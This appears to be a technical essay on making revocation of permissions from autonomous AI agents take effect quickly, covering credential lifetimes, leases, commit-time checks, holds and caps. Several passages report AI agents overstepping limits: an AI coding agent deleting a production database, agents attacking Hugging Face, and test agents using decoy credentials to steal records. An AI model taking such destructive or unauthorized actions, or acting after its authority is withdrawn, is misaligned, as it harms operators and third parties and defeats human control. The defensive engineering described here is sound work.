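# Making revocation take effect before harm is done: credential lifetimes, reversible states and denial by default in autonomous systems

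## Why withdrawn permission keeps working

In computer security, revocation means withdrawing a permission granted earlier, as when a company ends a departing employee's access to its files or a bank cancels a stolen card. Permissions can also be revoked from autonomous systems, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Many of these systems are now AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as databases, email and payment services.

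Software usually keeps acting for seconds, minutes or hours after an administrator revokes its permission, because other machines still accept the old permission. The *revocation lag* is the time from the decision to revoke until the last effect accepted under the old permission. How much lag a system can tolerate depends on the *time to consequence*, which runs from the start of an action until nobody can prevent or undo its harm.

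### One request, from grant to effect

In an invented example, an online shop runs its operations through an AI agent that directs ten worker agents. Each worker makes up to 20 calls a second to the shop's internal services. Together, the workers read customer and stock records, change prices, email customers and pay suppliers. They can also delete a database.

Suppose the head of finance lets the agent pay supplier invoices. She has given it *authority*, meaning permission to perform a stated kind of action, granted by someone entitled to grant it. A central service, the *issuer*, records the grant and would also record any later withdrawal. After recording the grant, the issuer sends the worker that handles invoices a *credential*, the data a system presents to show that it holds authority. This credential is a token, a short text listing the worker's name, the actions it may take and when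 the token expires. The issuer adds a digital signature, a value that only the issuer can compute and any service can verify.

The worker now sends the shop's payments service a request to pay a $400 invoice, with the token attached. The payments service verifies the signature, compares the expiry time with its own clock and confirms that the token covers payments. It then instructs the bank, which transfers the money. A component that checks authority and then accepts or refuses an action is an *enforcement point*. Larger systems often split this job in two. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, argue for separating the component that decides whether policy permits an action from the one that enforces the decision, partly so that an investigator can later compare their records. In either design, the worker's actions go through until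 the enforcement point refuses them.

The head of finance can end the agent's authority with one sentence, but the worker still has the token, and the token still passes all three checks. A credential can also outlast the authority behind it when nobody has revoked anything. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a credential can still be valid when another agent has already spent the full sum that the task allowed, or when an earlier attempt at the same purchase has already gone through. Bucci and colleagues describe credentials that keep authorizing actions after the job that justified them is over, which they call "ghost execution".

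### Why systems copy authority

The payments service could avoid stale tokens by asking the issuer about every request. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access to web services, allows this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two styles of access token. A handle refers to a record at the issuer, which the receiving service must look up each time a client presents the token, so revocation takes effect at the next lookup. A self-contained token carries the grant inside it, so the service does not need to contact the issuer. To revoke such a token immediately, the issuer needs another channel to the service, which the specification does not define.

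Lookups take time and make the shop depend on the issuer. At full speed the shop's workers make 200 calls a second, so the issuer would have to handle 200 lookups a second, and each price change and each email would wait for a round trip over the network. If the issuer went down, the shop would stop too. A service that verifies signed tokens by itself avoids both problems, which is why engineers use self-contained tokens even though they know these are hard to revoke.

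Systems that check a token with its issuer may also cache the reply. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized this check, in which the issuer's reply to the enforcement point includes a field that marks the token as active or not. The standard lets the enforcement point reuse that reply for a while. Caching it for longer reduces traffic to the issuer but lengthens the period in which a revoked token still works. The standard sets no duration, except that a reply may not be reused past the token's own expiry time. Designers must choose one by weighing how sensitive the resource is and how likely a revocation is in the meantime. Highly sensitive environments can disable caching, which increases traffic.

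In all these arrangements the enforcement point acts on a copy. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) describes every token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the issuer created it, and compares revocation to the cache coherence problem in processor design. Each core of a multi-core chip keeps its own copies of data from main memory. When one core writes a new value, the copies elsewhere are wrong until something updates or invalidates them. In Parakhin's comparison, a revocation is the write, and the credentials agents still hold are the outdated copies. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a chip has physical wiring that carries the invalidation to every core, whereas an authorization system has only whatever protocol its designers built.

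A token's signature proves only that the issuer made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, so it can't show whether permission has since been withdrawn. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about web interfaces, notes that nobody can un-sign data already in circulation, so revoking a token means giving the enforcement point newer information than the token carries.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They also advised suspicion of any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of a check, because the system must update every remembered result when authority changes. A token is a remembered result that is hard to update, because the worker carries it and can present it to any service that trusts the issuer's signature.

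### "Revoked at the issuer" and "no longer accepted anywhere"

An administrator who revokes a credential usually sees a confirmation, but it covers only the issuer's records. OAuth, for example, commonly uses two tokens: an access token, which the client presents to services, and a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues require issuers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. An issuer can therefore follow the standard, revoke the shop agent's refresh token and report success, while every access token already issued keeps working until it expires. Even when the issuer does revoke access tokens, the specification notes that some servers may receive the update later than others.

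In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026), who works for the security vendor Aikido, measured a delay of this kind from outside Google. In each of ten trials over two days, he created a Google API key (a long string that identifies a calling program and gives it access), deleted it, and kept sending three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. The deleted keys worked for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google told users in its deletion dialog that a deleted key could no longer make requests.

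Within those windows, some requests succeeded while others failed. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. When Leon sent requests in parallel from machines in three regions, the machine in Southeast Asia had far fewer successes than those in the United States and Europe, a difference he could not explain from outside Google. One refused request is therefore weak evidence that access has ended, since the next may reach a server that has not received the update. Google's console offered no way to speed up the deletion or confirm that it was complete.

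Ten trials by one vendor make a small sample, and Leon warns that the true worst case may be longer because he deliberately kept his request rate low. On infrastructure of the same scale, Google's service account keys stopped working in about 5 seconds and its newer Gemini keys in about a minute. The 23-minute delay therefore came from how Google had built one kind of credential, not from scale alone. Google first closed the report as a known property of the system, then reopened it on May 22, 2026 as a top-priority bug.

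Large cloud services often use eventual consistency, in which an update takes time to reach every server. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns customers that Amazon's permission service works this way and that their applications must allow for the delay. Even a short delay can be enough for an attacker. Leon cites an earlier finding by the researcher Eduard Agavriloae that AWS keys could still create new credentials for about four seconds after being deleted. Those credentials keep working after the old key stops, so the operator must revoke them too.

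### The gap between checking and acting

Suppose the shop gives up copies altogether, and the payments service checks every request with the issuer instead of reusing an earlier answer. At 10:00 the service checks a supplier payment, gets approval, and puts the payment in a queue that goes to the bank at 10:05. At 10:02 the head of finance revokes the agent's authority, but the payment still goes out three minutes later.

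The service's information was up to date when it checked permission at 10:00, but the answer was wrong by the time the service acted on it at 10:05. Security engineers call this a *time of check to time of use* (TOCTOU) problem. It deserves separate treatment from the stale token because shortening token lifetimes doesn't fix it. Even if the shop cut them to one second, the queued payment would still go out.

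Bucci and colleagues argue that delegated authority in general has this problem, because systems typically check authority when they issue a credential or open a session, and the action comes later. They argue that human users mostly closed this gap themselves, since a person who loses authority in the middle of a task stops, while an agent with no instruction to escalate carries on. They also accept that a race between a request and its revocation is unavoidable, because the two messages travel separately and either may arrive first. So they care less about how fast a revocation spreads than about whether the enforcement point must have the current state before it acts. This seems like the right goal, but it brings back the burden of checking, and designers have to decide which actions justify it.

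Revoking a credential has no effect on requests that have already passed the enforcement point. Zhou and Zhang note that once an agent has submitted a request, preventing its effect requires the cooperation of the service executing it, and that no revocation recalls information a recipient already has. If the shop's worker sends a payment and the request times out, revoking the worker's authority blocks a second attempt but doesn't establish whether the first went through, so someone has to ask the bank.

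Stopping work midway can also do harm. Saltzer and Schroeder described an owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may cause severe disruption. In the shop, revoking permission halfway through a price update leaves half the catalog at the old prices and half at the new.

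### What speed does to a short delay

A stale permission can let through as many actions as the rate of action multiplied by the time left before it expires. Parakhin uses this calculation to show why delays that suited human users do not suit software. Sixty seconds of leftover validity allows about 60 actions by a person clicking once a second, and 6,000 by a program making a hundred calls a second. The shop's ten workers, each making 20 calls a second, could make 12,000 calls in that time.

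| Calls per second | 5 seconds left | 60 seconds left | 23 minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 1,380 |
| 100 | 500 | 6,000 | 138,000 |
| 200 (the shop) | 1,000 | 12,000 | 276,000 |

These are upper limits, reached only if the agent works at full speed and every call succeeds. In Leon's trials, only some calls succeeded.

Parakhin also ran a simulation in which an agent making 100 calls per time step, with 60 steps left on its credential, made exactly 6,000 unauthorized calls in each of ten runs. The simulation just multiplies those two numbers, so it adds little to the arithmetic, which is enough to support his argument. He also presents a well-known accident, in which an AI coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database, as a case of the same failure, but he offers no evidence that a revoked or outdated credential played any part in it.

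Parakhin concedes that a limit on the number of unauthorized calls does not limit the harm any one of them can do. Twelve thousand surplus reads of the stock records may do the shop no harm. The agent can send two hundred emails in a second, and the shop cannot recall them once they reach customers. Deleting the database takes a single call, so for that action almost any lag is too long. The shop can correct a wrong price within the hour, though it will have made some bad sales. An engineer therefore needs a separate figure for acceptable lag for each kind of action, rather than one for the whole agent, set after measuring where the delay arises.

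### The available responses

Designers can deal with stale copies in two ways. They can make credentials expire on their own, either by giving each one a short lifetime or by using a lease, which ends at a set time unless the issuer renews it. They can also end a credential early, either by sending the revocation to the enforcement points or by placing a *fence* there, a marker that makes them refuse everything issued under an older grant.

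Permission can be withdrawn between the check and the action, so systems need a commit-time check, which tests current authority in the same indivisible step that makes the effect durable. Where even that check may come too late, a *hold* delays a prepared action so that someone can cancel it without loss. *Compensation*, such as a refund, offsets an action that has already gone through. Sub-agents and queued jobs need a record of the grant they depend on, so that its withdrawal also applies to them. Designers must also decide in advance whether an enforcement point that cannot confirm authority refuses the action (failing closed) or allows it (failing open).

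## Measure the delay and set a limit for it

The revocation lag starts only when someone decides to revoke, and by then an agent may have been doing harm for some time. To limit the harm, an engineer needs to know the *total response time*, which is the time it takes to detect a problem and decide to revoke, plus the revocation lag.

### The stages of delay

Suppose one of the shop's worker agents starts paying forged invoices at 10:00. A monitoring program detects an unfamiliar bank account and alerts the head of finance at 10:04. She revokes the agent's authority at 10:05. The revocation takes 50 seconds to reach the payments service, which needs another 10 seconds to drop its cached approvals and start refusing requests. By then the service has accepted some payments, and the last of these goes from its queue to the bank at 10:11.

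| Stage | Ends when | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | a person or program raises an alert | 4 min |
| Deciding | someone entitled to do so orders the revocation | 1 min |
| Spreading | every enforcement point has the news | 50 s |
| Enforcing | every enforcement point refuses the old authority | 10 s |
| Finishing | the last accepted work takes effect, or someone cancels it | 5 min |

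The total response time is 11 minutes, and the revocation lag accounts for six of them. An engineer who timed only how quickly the payments service began refusing requests would report one minute.

Each stage lasts as long as its slowest component. The finishing stage is the easiest to underestimate, because whoever revokes access may not be able to see the work. Zhou and Zhang give three examples: a sub-agent that continues after its parent changes the plan, a cached result that remains after access to its source is lost, and a retry that repeats an operation whose outcome is unknown.

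### The design condition

For each kind of action, the total response time must be shorter than the time to consequence:

detecting + deciding + spreading + enforcing + finishing < time to consequence

Both the delay and its limit start at the first harmful action, which has the earliest deadline. After revocation takes effect, someone still has to reverse what the agent did, so if a reversal takes ten minutes, the deadline falls ten minutes before the harm becomes permanent.

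A queue adds to the time to consequence only if somebody can cancel the items in it. In the example nobody could, so the five minutes in the queue postponed a loss that was already certain.

Some actions have a time to consequence of zero. The left side of the inequality is always positive, so faster revocation cannot satisfy it for these actions. The enforcement point must either refuse the action at commit or hold it so that the time to consequence is no longer zero. Refusing at commit works only if the agent lacks authority at that moment. If the shop's agent has standing permission to delete databases and nobody has noticed a problem yet, even a check that uses fully up-to-date permissions will approve the deletion. The shop should therefore require a fresh approval for each such action instead of granting standing permission.

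### Two precedents from industrial safety

Chemical plants and refineries already use a limit of this kind. IEC 61511, the international standard for their automatic safety systems, calls it the *process safety time*. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), this is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. It depends only on the process, and the safety equipment has to respond within it. *Process Safety Time*, from the engineering equipment users' association EEMUA, adds that the equipment should be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

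Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee that maintains the standard, criticized the term in January 2025 on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis. In his example, a cooling pump fails and a reactor slowly heats up. The clock starts when the pump fails, but the safety system cannot react until the temperature reaches the trip point, the reading that triggers it. That may take minutes. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, divides the period in the same way:

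process safety time = time to trip + available response time

Marszal's committee planned to base requirements on the second term, which it would call *maximum equipment response time*. The set of standards the IEC (2026) began selling in February 2026 still contained the 2016 edition, so the older term remains official.

Alerts on software agents have trip points too. If the shop's monitor raises an alarm once an agent has spent $10,000 in a day, no one has a reason to act while the agent pays the first $9,000 of forged invoices. The interval between checks adds to the delay. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* describes a rule for electronic safety systems that the interval between diagnostic tests plus the time to act must be less than the process safety time. A monitor that inspects payments every five minutes can therefore use five minutes of that time before anyone sees an alert.

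Marszal also wants a separate limit for each component, because a valve supplier can't use a figure for the whole system. He usually starts with ten seconds in total, with one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. The shop could likewise set separate limits for its monitoring staff, its issuer and each of its services.

Many engineers leave a margin by requiring the response to take less than half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, considers this somewhat arbitrary and bases the margin on how much the equipment will slow down before its next overhaul. His condition, with each response time taken at the end of the equipment's service period, is:

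sensor + logic + final element < process safety time − trip delay

The trip delay allows for an imprecise trip setting. The final element is the part that acts, such as a valve. Dearden starts the process safety time at the trip point, whereas the standard starts it at the original failure. A reviewer who sees the term in a design document should ask which starting point the author used.

A second precedent concerns guards on machines. A light curtain is a row of beams that stops a machine when a hand breaks one of them, and it must stand far enough away for the machine to stop before the hand arrives. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019), which reproduces the international standard ISO 13855:2010, gives the distance as:

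S = K × T + C

Here S is the minimum distance, K is the speed of approach, and C is how far a hand can travel past the curtain before the curtain detects it. T is the time from when the beam is broken until the machine is harmless, which is the curtain's reaction time plus the machine's stopping time. In one example, the curtain reacts in 30 milliseconds and the machine stops in 60. If the hand moves at 2,000 mm per second and C is zero, the curtain must stand at least 180 mm away.

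ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) has replaced the 2010 edition. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where DDS replaces C and Z covers further allowances such as measurement error.

A designer who cannot make the machine stop sooner moves the curtain further back. The equivalent for an agent is a hold, which adds time between a request and its effect. The 2010 text also lists cases where the rule does not apply, including machines that cannot stop in mid-cycle and machines with unpredictable stopping times. Deleting a database resembles a machine that cannot stop in mid-cycle, and it also needs a different safeguard.

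### How many measurements are enough

The 2010 standard calls for at least ten measurements of stopping time, each with the stop signal given at the worst realistic moment. The designer then uses the highest value or the mean plus three standard deviations, whichever is greater. The mean alone is generally not acceptable, because the machine would take longer than that about half the time. The standard also advises against discarding outliers unless they are clearly measurement errors.

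Most of this advice applies to software, but ten runs are too few to find the slow cases. The chance that all ten miss the slowest 5% of cases is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. Leon's ten trials with deleted Google keys have the same weakness.

The three-standard-deviation rule assumes a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, but detection times rarely follow one. Suppose the shop detects half of all problems and decides what to do about them within five minutes, and the 95th percentile is 40 minutes. A normal curve through those two points would place about 40% of detections before the problem began. The shop should instead use the percentiles it observes for detection.

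### When detection takes most of the time

On August 1, 2012, the automated order router of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, was processing 212 small customer orders, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* issued by the SEC, the US market regulator. Over 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders to the stock market and obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. It did this because a coding defect left it unable to recognize when orders had been filled, as CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains.

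Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015), a reposted news report, adds that the firm had ignored dozens of error messages before the orders began. Short-lived credentials would not have helped, because the router would have kept renewing them until someone at Knight decided to cut it off. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally, which would remove the wait for a human decision.

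Detection can also take days. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13, 2026. OpenAI attributed the attack to its agents on July 20, nine days after it began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A victim can block the traffic without knowing who is behind it, but an operator has no reason to revoke its own agents' authority until it at least suspects that they are responsible.

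In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested a way to speed up both detection and decision. A server offered clients a decoy credential that no legitimate program has any reason to use, and a gateway automatically revoked any client that presented it. In one run with five attacking AI agents, three used the decoy and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the server offered it. The gateway revoked each agent on its first use of the decoy, so nearly all of that time passed before the agent tried it.

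In a separate test on Google's cloud, a client logged in to a decoy server, and the gateway refused its next request for protected records within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds. Both figures are single observations from a small laboratory, but they suggest that once the decision is automatic, waiting for the agent to reveal itself can take over a hundred times longer than all the steps that follow.

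The gateway never revoked the other two attackers in that run. An average of detection times leaves such cases out and so makes detection look better than it is. In a further 60 sessions, split evenly between three setups, an agent stole the protected records in all 20 sessions where the server leaked a real key and in none of the 20 where Ghifiardi had removed the leak. Adding the decoy led to a revocation in 19 of the last 20 sessions, but it could not reduce thefts further because removing the agent's access to the leaked key had already prevented them.

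Automatic decisions also bring false alarms. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure, such as the 15-minute revocation in these tests. The agents ran on small models with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

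### What each response changes

Faster revocation cannot make up for slow detection. The available responses affect different terms in the inequality, and some change the amount of harm without changing any of the times.

| Response | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring, automatic decisions | Shortens detecting and deciding | Everything after the decision |
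| Short credential lifetimes | Shortens spreading, because old copies expire sooner | Detecting and deciding |
| Revocation notices to enforcement points | Shortens spreading | Detecting and deciding |
| Action caps | Limits how many actions fit into the delay | The length of the delay |
| Commit-time checks | Closes the gap between the check and the effect | Actions committed before anyone revokes |
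| Holds | Lengthens the time to consequence | The response time itself |

Caps and holds are the only entries that help when detection is slow and nobody can speed it up. A cap applies from the first action, even if nobody has noticed a problem, but a hold helps only if someone notices before it ends.

### The shop's five actions

The shop can now check each of its agent's actions against the condition. If detecting and deciding take 5 minutes at the median and 40 at the 95th percentile, and spreading and enforcing take one more minute, the total response time is 6 minutes at the median and 41 at the 95th percentile. Finishing adds no time because the shop's staff can now cancel queued payments.

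The times to consequence are also assumptions. The warehouse waits an hour before shipping an order, so staff have that long to correct a wrong price and cancel the sales made at it. Each payment spends five minutes in the queue, and the shop treats it as final once the bank has it. An email can't be recalled once it is sent, and a worker that has read a customer's record can pass it on immediately. Backups would restore most of a deleted database but not the latest orders.

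| Action | Time to consequence | Response in 6 min (median) | Response in 41 min (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a price | 60 min | In time | In time |
| Pay a supplier | 5 min | Too late | Too late |
| Email a customer | 0 | Too late | Too late |
| Read a customer record | 0 | Too late | Too late |
| Delete a database | 0 | Too late | Too late |

Only price changes pass. Their 19-minute margin means the slow-case response could take 46% longer and still meet the deadline. This design would fail the half-the-time rule, while Dearden's method would require estimating how much the response is likely to slow down, for instance as the shop adds services that must each be notified of a revocation.

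Even the median response is too slow for payments, and shorter-lived tokens would not fix that. If the shop cut the revocation lag from one minute to one second, the median response would still take 5 minutes and 1 second. The shop needs to either hold payments for more than 41 minutes or require a separate approval before each one. Even a 41-minute hold would be too short for about one problem in twenty, so the shop may want a longer one for large sums.

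The lag matters more for prices. If price changes relied on a credential that kept working for 23 minutes after deletion, as the slowest of Leon's keys did, the slow-case response would take 63 minutes and miss the 60-minute deadline.

For the remaining actions, the shop has to limit in advance what the agent can do. It can hold outgoing emails. Holding a read is less useful because the worker needs the record to do its job, so the shop should instead restrict which records each worker can open. Deletion should require a person's approval every time.

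### Why a count of actions does not measure severity

In 41 minutes the shop's ten workers could make 492,000 calls. A cap of 1,000 calls an hour would greatly reduce that number, but Parakhin's caveat about counting calls would still apply, because a single call could email the entire customer list or pay an invoice of any size.

Knight's case shows that the number of actions can be a poor guide to their effects. The 212 customer orders led to over 4 million executions, and the firm's loss depended on the size and price of the positions it ended up with. The market access rule that Knight broke sets its limits in money. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that brokers must have controls against orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds.

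A cap should therefore use the same unit as the harm. For the shop, that means dollars paid per hour, customers emailed per day and customer records read per task. The shop could also limit how far any price moves from its previous value. It should apply each cap to all ten workers together, since ten workers with a $5,000 limit each can pay out $50,000.

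## Choose how long a credential lives

Of the shop's five actions, only price changes met their deadline, and a slow revocation would have made them miss it. The simplest way to limit the revocation lag is to issue credentials that expire soon. A service that checks expiry times will refuse an expired credential even if nobody has told it about the revocation. But agents have to contact the issuer more often, and they can't keep working for as long if the issuer goes down.

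### Leases

Gray and Cheriton studied this trade-off in *Leases* (1989) for workstations that kept local copies of files from a central server. A copy went out of date whenever someone changed the original. They had the server send each file with a lease that lasted for a fixed *term* of perhaps ten seconds.

During the lease term, the workstation can read its copy without contacting the server. Before changing the file, the server requests approval from every workstation with a lease on it, and each workstation that approves discards its copy. If a workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for that workstation's lease to expire before making the change. A workstation whose lease has expired must renew it before using its copy again, and it receives the new version if the file has changed.

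The server doesn't need to reach a workstation to end its lease, because both machines have a record of when the lease expires. Credentials can work the same way. If the shop's tokens last one minute and the head of finance revokes the agent's authority at 10:05, the issuer stops renewing them. By 10:06, apart from clock errors, every token has expired, even if the network between the issuer and the payments service is down. So she knows by what time the old tokens will have stopped working, whereas Leon couldn't find this out from Google's console for the keys he deleted.

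Gray and Cheriton applied the same idea to programs and libraries that every workstation shares. The server regularly sends one broadcast that extends all the leases on these files. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for its leases to expire, without contacting any workstation.

Their workstations follow the rules and stop using expired copies. An agent might not, either because an attacker controls it or because a worker checks its token, pauses, and sends the request after the token has expired. The service that receives the request therefore has to check the expiry time itself.

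### Clock errors

Gray and Cheriton identified a fast server clock and a slow workstation clock as dangerous, because either can lead the server to change a file while a workstation is still relying on its lease. The opposite errors only cause extra traffic.

How long a token works depends on the clocks of the issuer, which sets the expiry time, and the service that checks it. A one-minute token works for 80 seconds if the payments service's clock is 20 seconds behind the issuer's, and for only 40 seconds if it is 20 seconds ahead. The shorter lifetime inconveniences the worker but gives nobody extra access. Any grace period a service allows after expiry, to avoid refusing valid requests over small clock differences, also adds to the revocation lag.

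Clock errors also limit how short a useful lifetime can be. Gray and Cheriton calculate how long a workstation can safely use a lease as:

usable term = term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If the result is negative, the usable term is zero. A five-second lease that takes one second to arrive, with a four-second allowance for clock error, has no usable time left. It is worse than no lease, because the server may still have to wait for it to expire before changing the file.

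A file server can avoid comparing clocks by sending the term as a duration, so the clocks only need to run at nearly the same rate. This doesn't work for tokens, because a worker can present one to a service that has no record of when the worker received it. The shop therefore has to synchronize its clocks and raise an alert if they drift apart.

### Let each service require recent evidence

One token may cover both price changes and payments, and a lifetime that suits prices may be too long for payments. The shop can solve this by letting each service limit the age of the tokens it accepts. Stubblebine (1995), in *Recent-secure authentication*, introduced the idea of enforcing revocation through such recency requirements. His later patent, *Specifying security protocols and policy constraints in distributed systems*, gives the test as:

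|current time − time stamp| ≤ δ

The time stamp records when a trusted party last confirmed a statement, such as "this worker may pay suppliers", and δ is the maximum age the service will accept. Stubblebine notes that no large distributed system can make revocation instant, because messages take time to arrive, but a designer can limit the delay by choosing δ.

He considers this safer than relying on revocation notices alone, because if an attacker blocks a notice, the service keeps accepting the old credential. A service that requires recent confirmation refuses the credential when none arrives. He would still send notices, since they may arrive before the time limit runs out.

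Rivest, in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, argues that the party accepting a credential should decide how recent the evidence of its validity must be, because that party bears the risk if the credential is out of date. In his example, an electronic badge checker guarding a sensitive room may need evidence of employment that is at most a day old, so a weekly list of revoked badges is not issued often enough. He adds that the simplest recent evidence is a newly issued certificate, and that the requester should fetch it to spare the busy service the work.

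In the shop, tokens could last 15 minutes, and the stock service could accept them until they expire. The payments service could accept only tokens issued within the last minute, so a worker would fetch a new one before paying a supplier. Only payments would then require frequent renewal.

### What a shorter lifetime costs

Let L be a credential's lifetime, r the time between renewals, ε the largest expected clock error and N the number of agents. Then:

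- worst leftover validity = L + ε
- renewals per second = N / r
- guaranteed outage tolerance = L − r

The worst case for revocation is that someone revokes authority just after the issuer has renewed a credential. The worst case for an outage is that the issuer fails just before an agent renews, leaving the agent only the time left on its current credential.

If agents replace credentials only when they expire, and revocation comes at a random moment, a revoked credential has half its lifetime left on average. Agents that renew halfway through always have at least half the lifetime left, so their average is three-quarters.

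The average lag for one credential understates the lag for a group, which lasts until the last credential expires. If the shop's ten workers each renew their credentials at expiry, and their expiry times are unrelated, the group's lag averages 10/11 of the lifetime, or about 91%, so engineers should plan for the full lifetime.

The formulas also show how revocation lag and outage tolerance are connected. Since the lifetime is the renewal interval plus the validity left at renewal:

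worst leftover validity = renewal interval + outage tolerance + clock error

For a given renewal interval, each extra second of outage tolerance adds a second to the worst-case revocation lag. The following table assumes that each worker makes 20 calls a second and that agents renew halfway through a credential's lifetime. It ignores clock error.

| Lifetime | Leftover calls, one worker | Leftover calls, ten workers | Renewals per second, 10,000 agents | Guaranteed outage tolerance |
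|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72,000 | 720,000 | 6 | 30 min |
| 15 minutes | 18,000 | 180,000 | 22 | 7.5 min |
| 5 minutes | 6,000 | 60,000 | 67 | 2.5 min |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 12,000 | 333 | 30 s |
| 10 seconds | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5 s |

Renewing halfway through a credential's lifetime is only a convention. With one-minute credentials, 10,000 agents that renew every 10 seconds can keep working through a 50-second outage, but they send the issuer 1,000 requests a second instead of the 333 they would send by renewing halfway through. These rates assume renewals are evenly spread. If all the agents start together and renew on a fixed schedule, the issuer receives 10,000 requests at once, so each agent should vary its renewal times at random.

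For a fast agent, even a short lifetime removes most of the traffic that checking every call would create. Gray and Cheriton calculated that, for files that only one workstation used, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to 10% of what contacting the server for every read would have produced. Their workstation read a file less than once a second. The shop's workers make calls more than 20 times as often, so a ten-second token would cover about 200 calls per worker. The ten workers would need one renewal a second in total, compared with 200 lookups a second if the services checked every call with the issuer.

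Lifetimes longer than this save the shop little traffic. They mainly help it keep working while the issuer is down, so the choice depends largely on how long an outage is likely to last.

### Lifetimes for the shop

Price changes have a 60-minute deadline. In the slow case, detecting the problem and deciding to revoke take 40 minutes, which leaves 20 for the revocation to take effect. If the shop relies on expiry alone, the token's lifetime plus clock error must be less than 20 minutes.

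A 15-minute token meets that condition, with a total response time of 55 minutes plus clock error. With a one-hour token, the response would take 100 minutes in the slow case and 65 even in the median case. If the workers renew the 15-minute token every three minutes, they can keep working through a 12-minute outage. The issuer then handles one renewal every 18 seconds for all ten workers, which is a negligible load.

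How long the shop must hold payments depends partly on the token lifetime. With 15-minute tokens, the hold must be longer than 55 minutes to cover the slow case. If the payments service accepts only tokens issued within the last minute, a little over 41 minutes is enough.

No lifetime is short enough to prevent harm from reading customer records, but a shorter one limits how many records the workers can read after the decision to revoke. The benefit shrinks once detection takes up most of the response time. The ten workers can make 60,000 calls in the five minutes that the shop typically needs to detect a problem and decide. One-hour tokens allow up to 720,000 more, and one-minute tokens up to 12,000 more. Cutting the lifetime from one minute to ten seconds reduces the total only from 72,000 calls to 62,000, so the shop would then gain more from faster detection.

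### Lifetimes in current systems

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) cites lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates. It gives one hour as typical for certificates under SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs verifiable identities. Amazon's cloud also defaults to one hour for the temporary credentials a program receives when it takes on a role.

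Credentials with these lifetimes limit the damage from a leak better than a permanent key does, but a one-hour credential still lets one of the shop's workers make 72,000 calls after revocation. An engineer who accepts the default should check that number against each action's deadline.

### Why the web moved to shorter certificates

Websites also use certificates, which have long been difficult to revoke. When a browser connects, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to that site. Anyone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site until browsers stop accepting the certificate.

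Certificate authorities publish signed lists of revoked certificates. In *Revocation*, Huston (2026) examined a list from Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, that contained 1,562 entries and was valid for nine days. A browser that kept its copy for the full period could miss a new revocation for up to nine days. Browsers generally did not download these lists while connecting to a site, because doing so took too long.

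The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser ask the authority about a single certificate instead. But the authority usually based its reply on its latest list, and the browser could reuse that reply. One reply that Huston reproduces was valid for a week. Browsers that used OCSP had to wait for an answer that could already be out of date, and many accepted the certificate if none came.

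The service was also expensive to run. Aas (2025) reports in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that it handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak in 2025. An outside network absorbed most of the traffic, handling more than 140,000 requests a second, while Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000 a second. Let's Encrypt turned the service off on August 6, 2025 and now publishes revocation information only in lists.

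Aas gives privacy as the main reason, because each request showed the authority which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The shop's issuer serves only the shop's own machines, so it does not have this problem, but the load and the dependence on a central service would affect it as they affected Let's Encrypt.

The CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. The limit drops to 200 days from March 15, 2026, 100 days from March 15, 2027 and 47 days from March 15, 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*).

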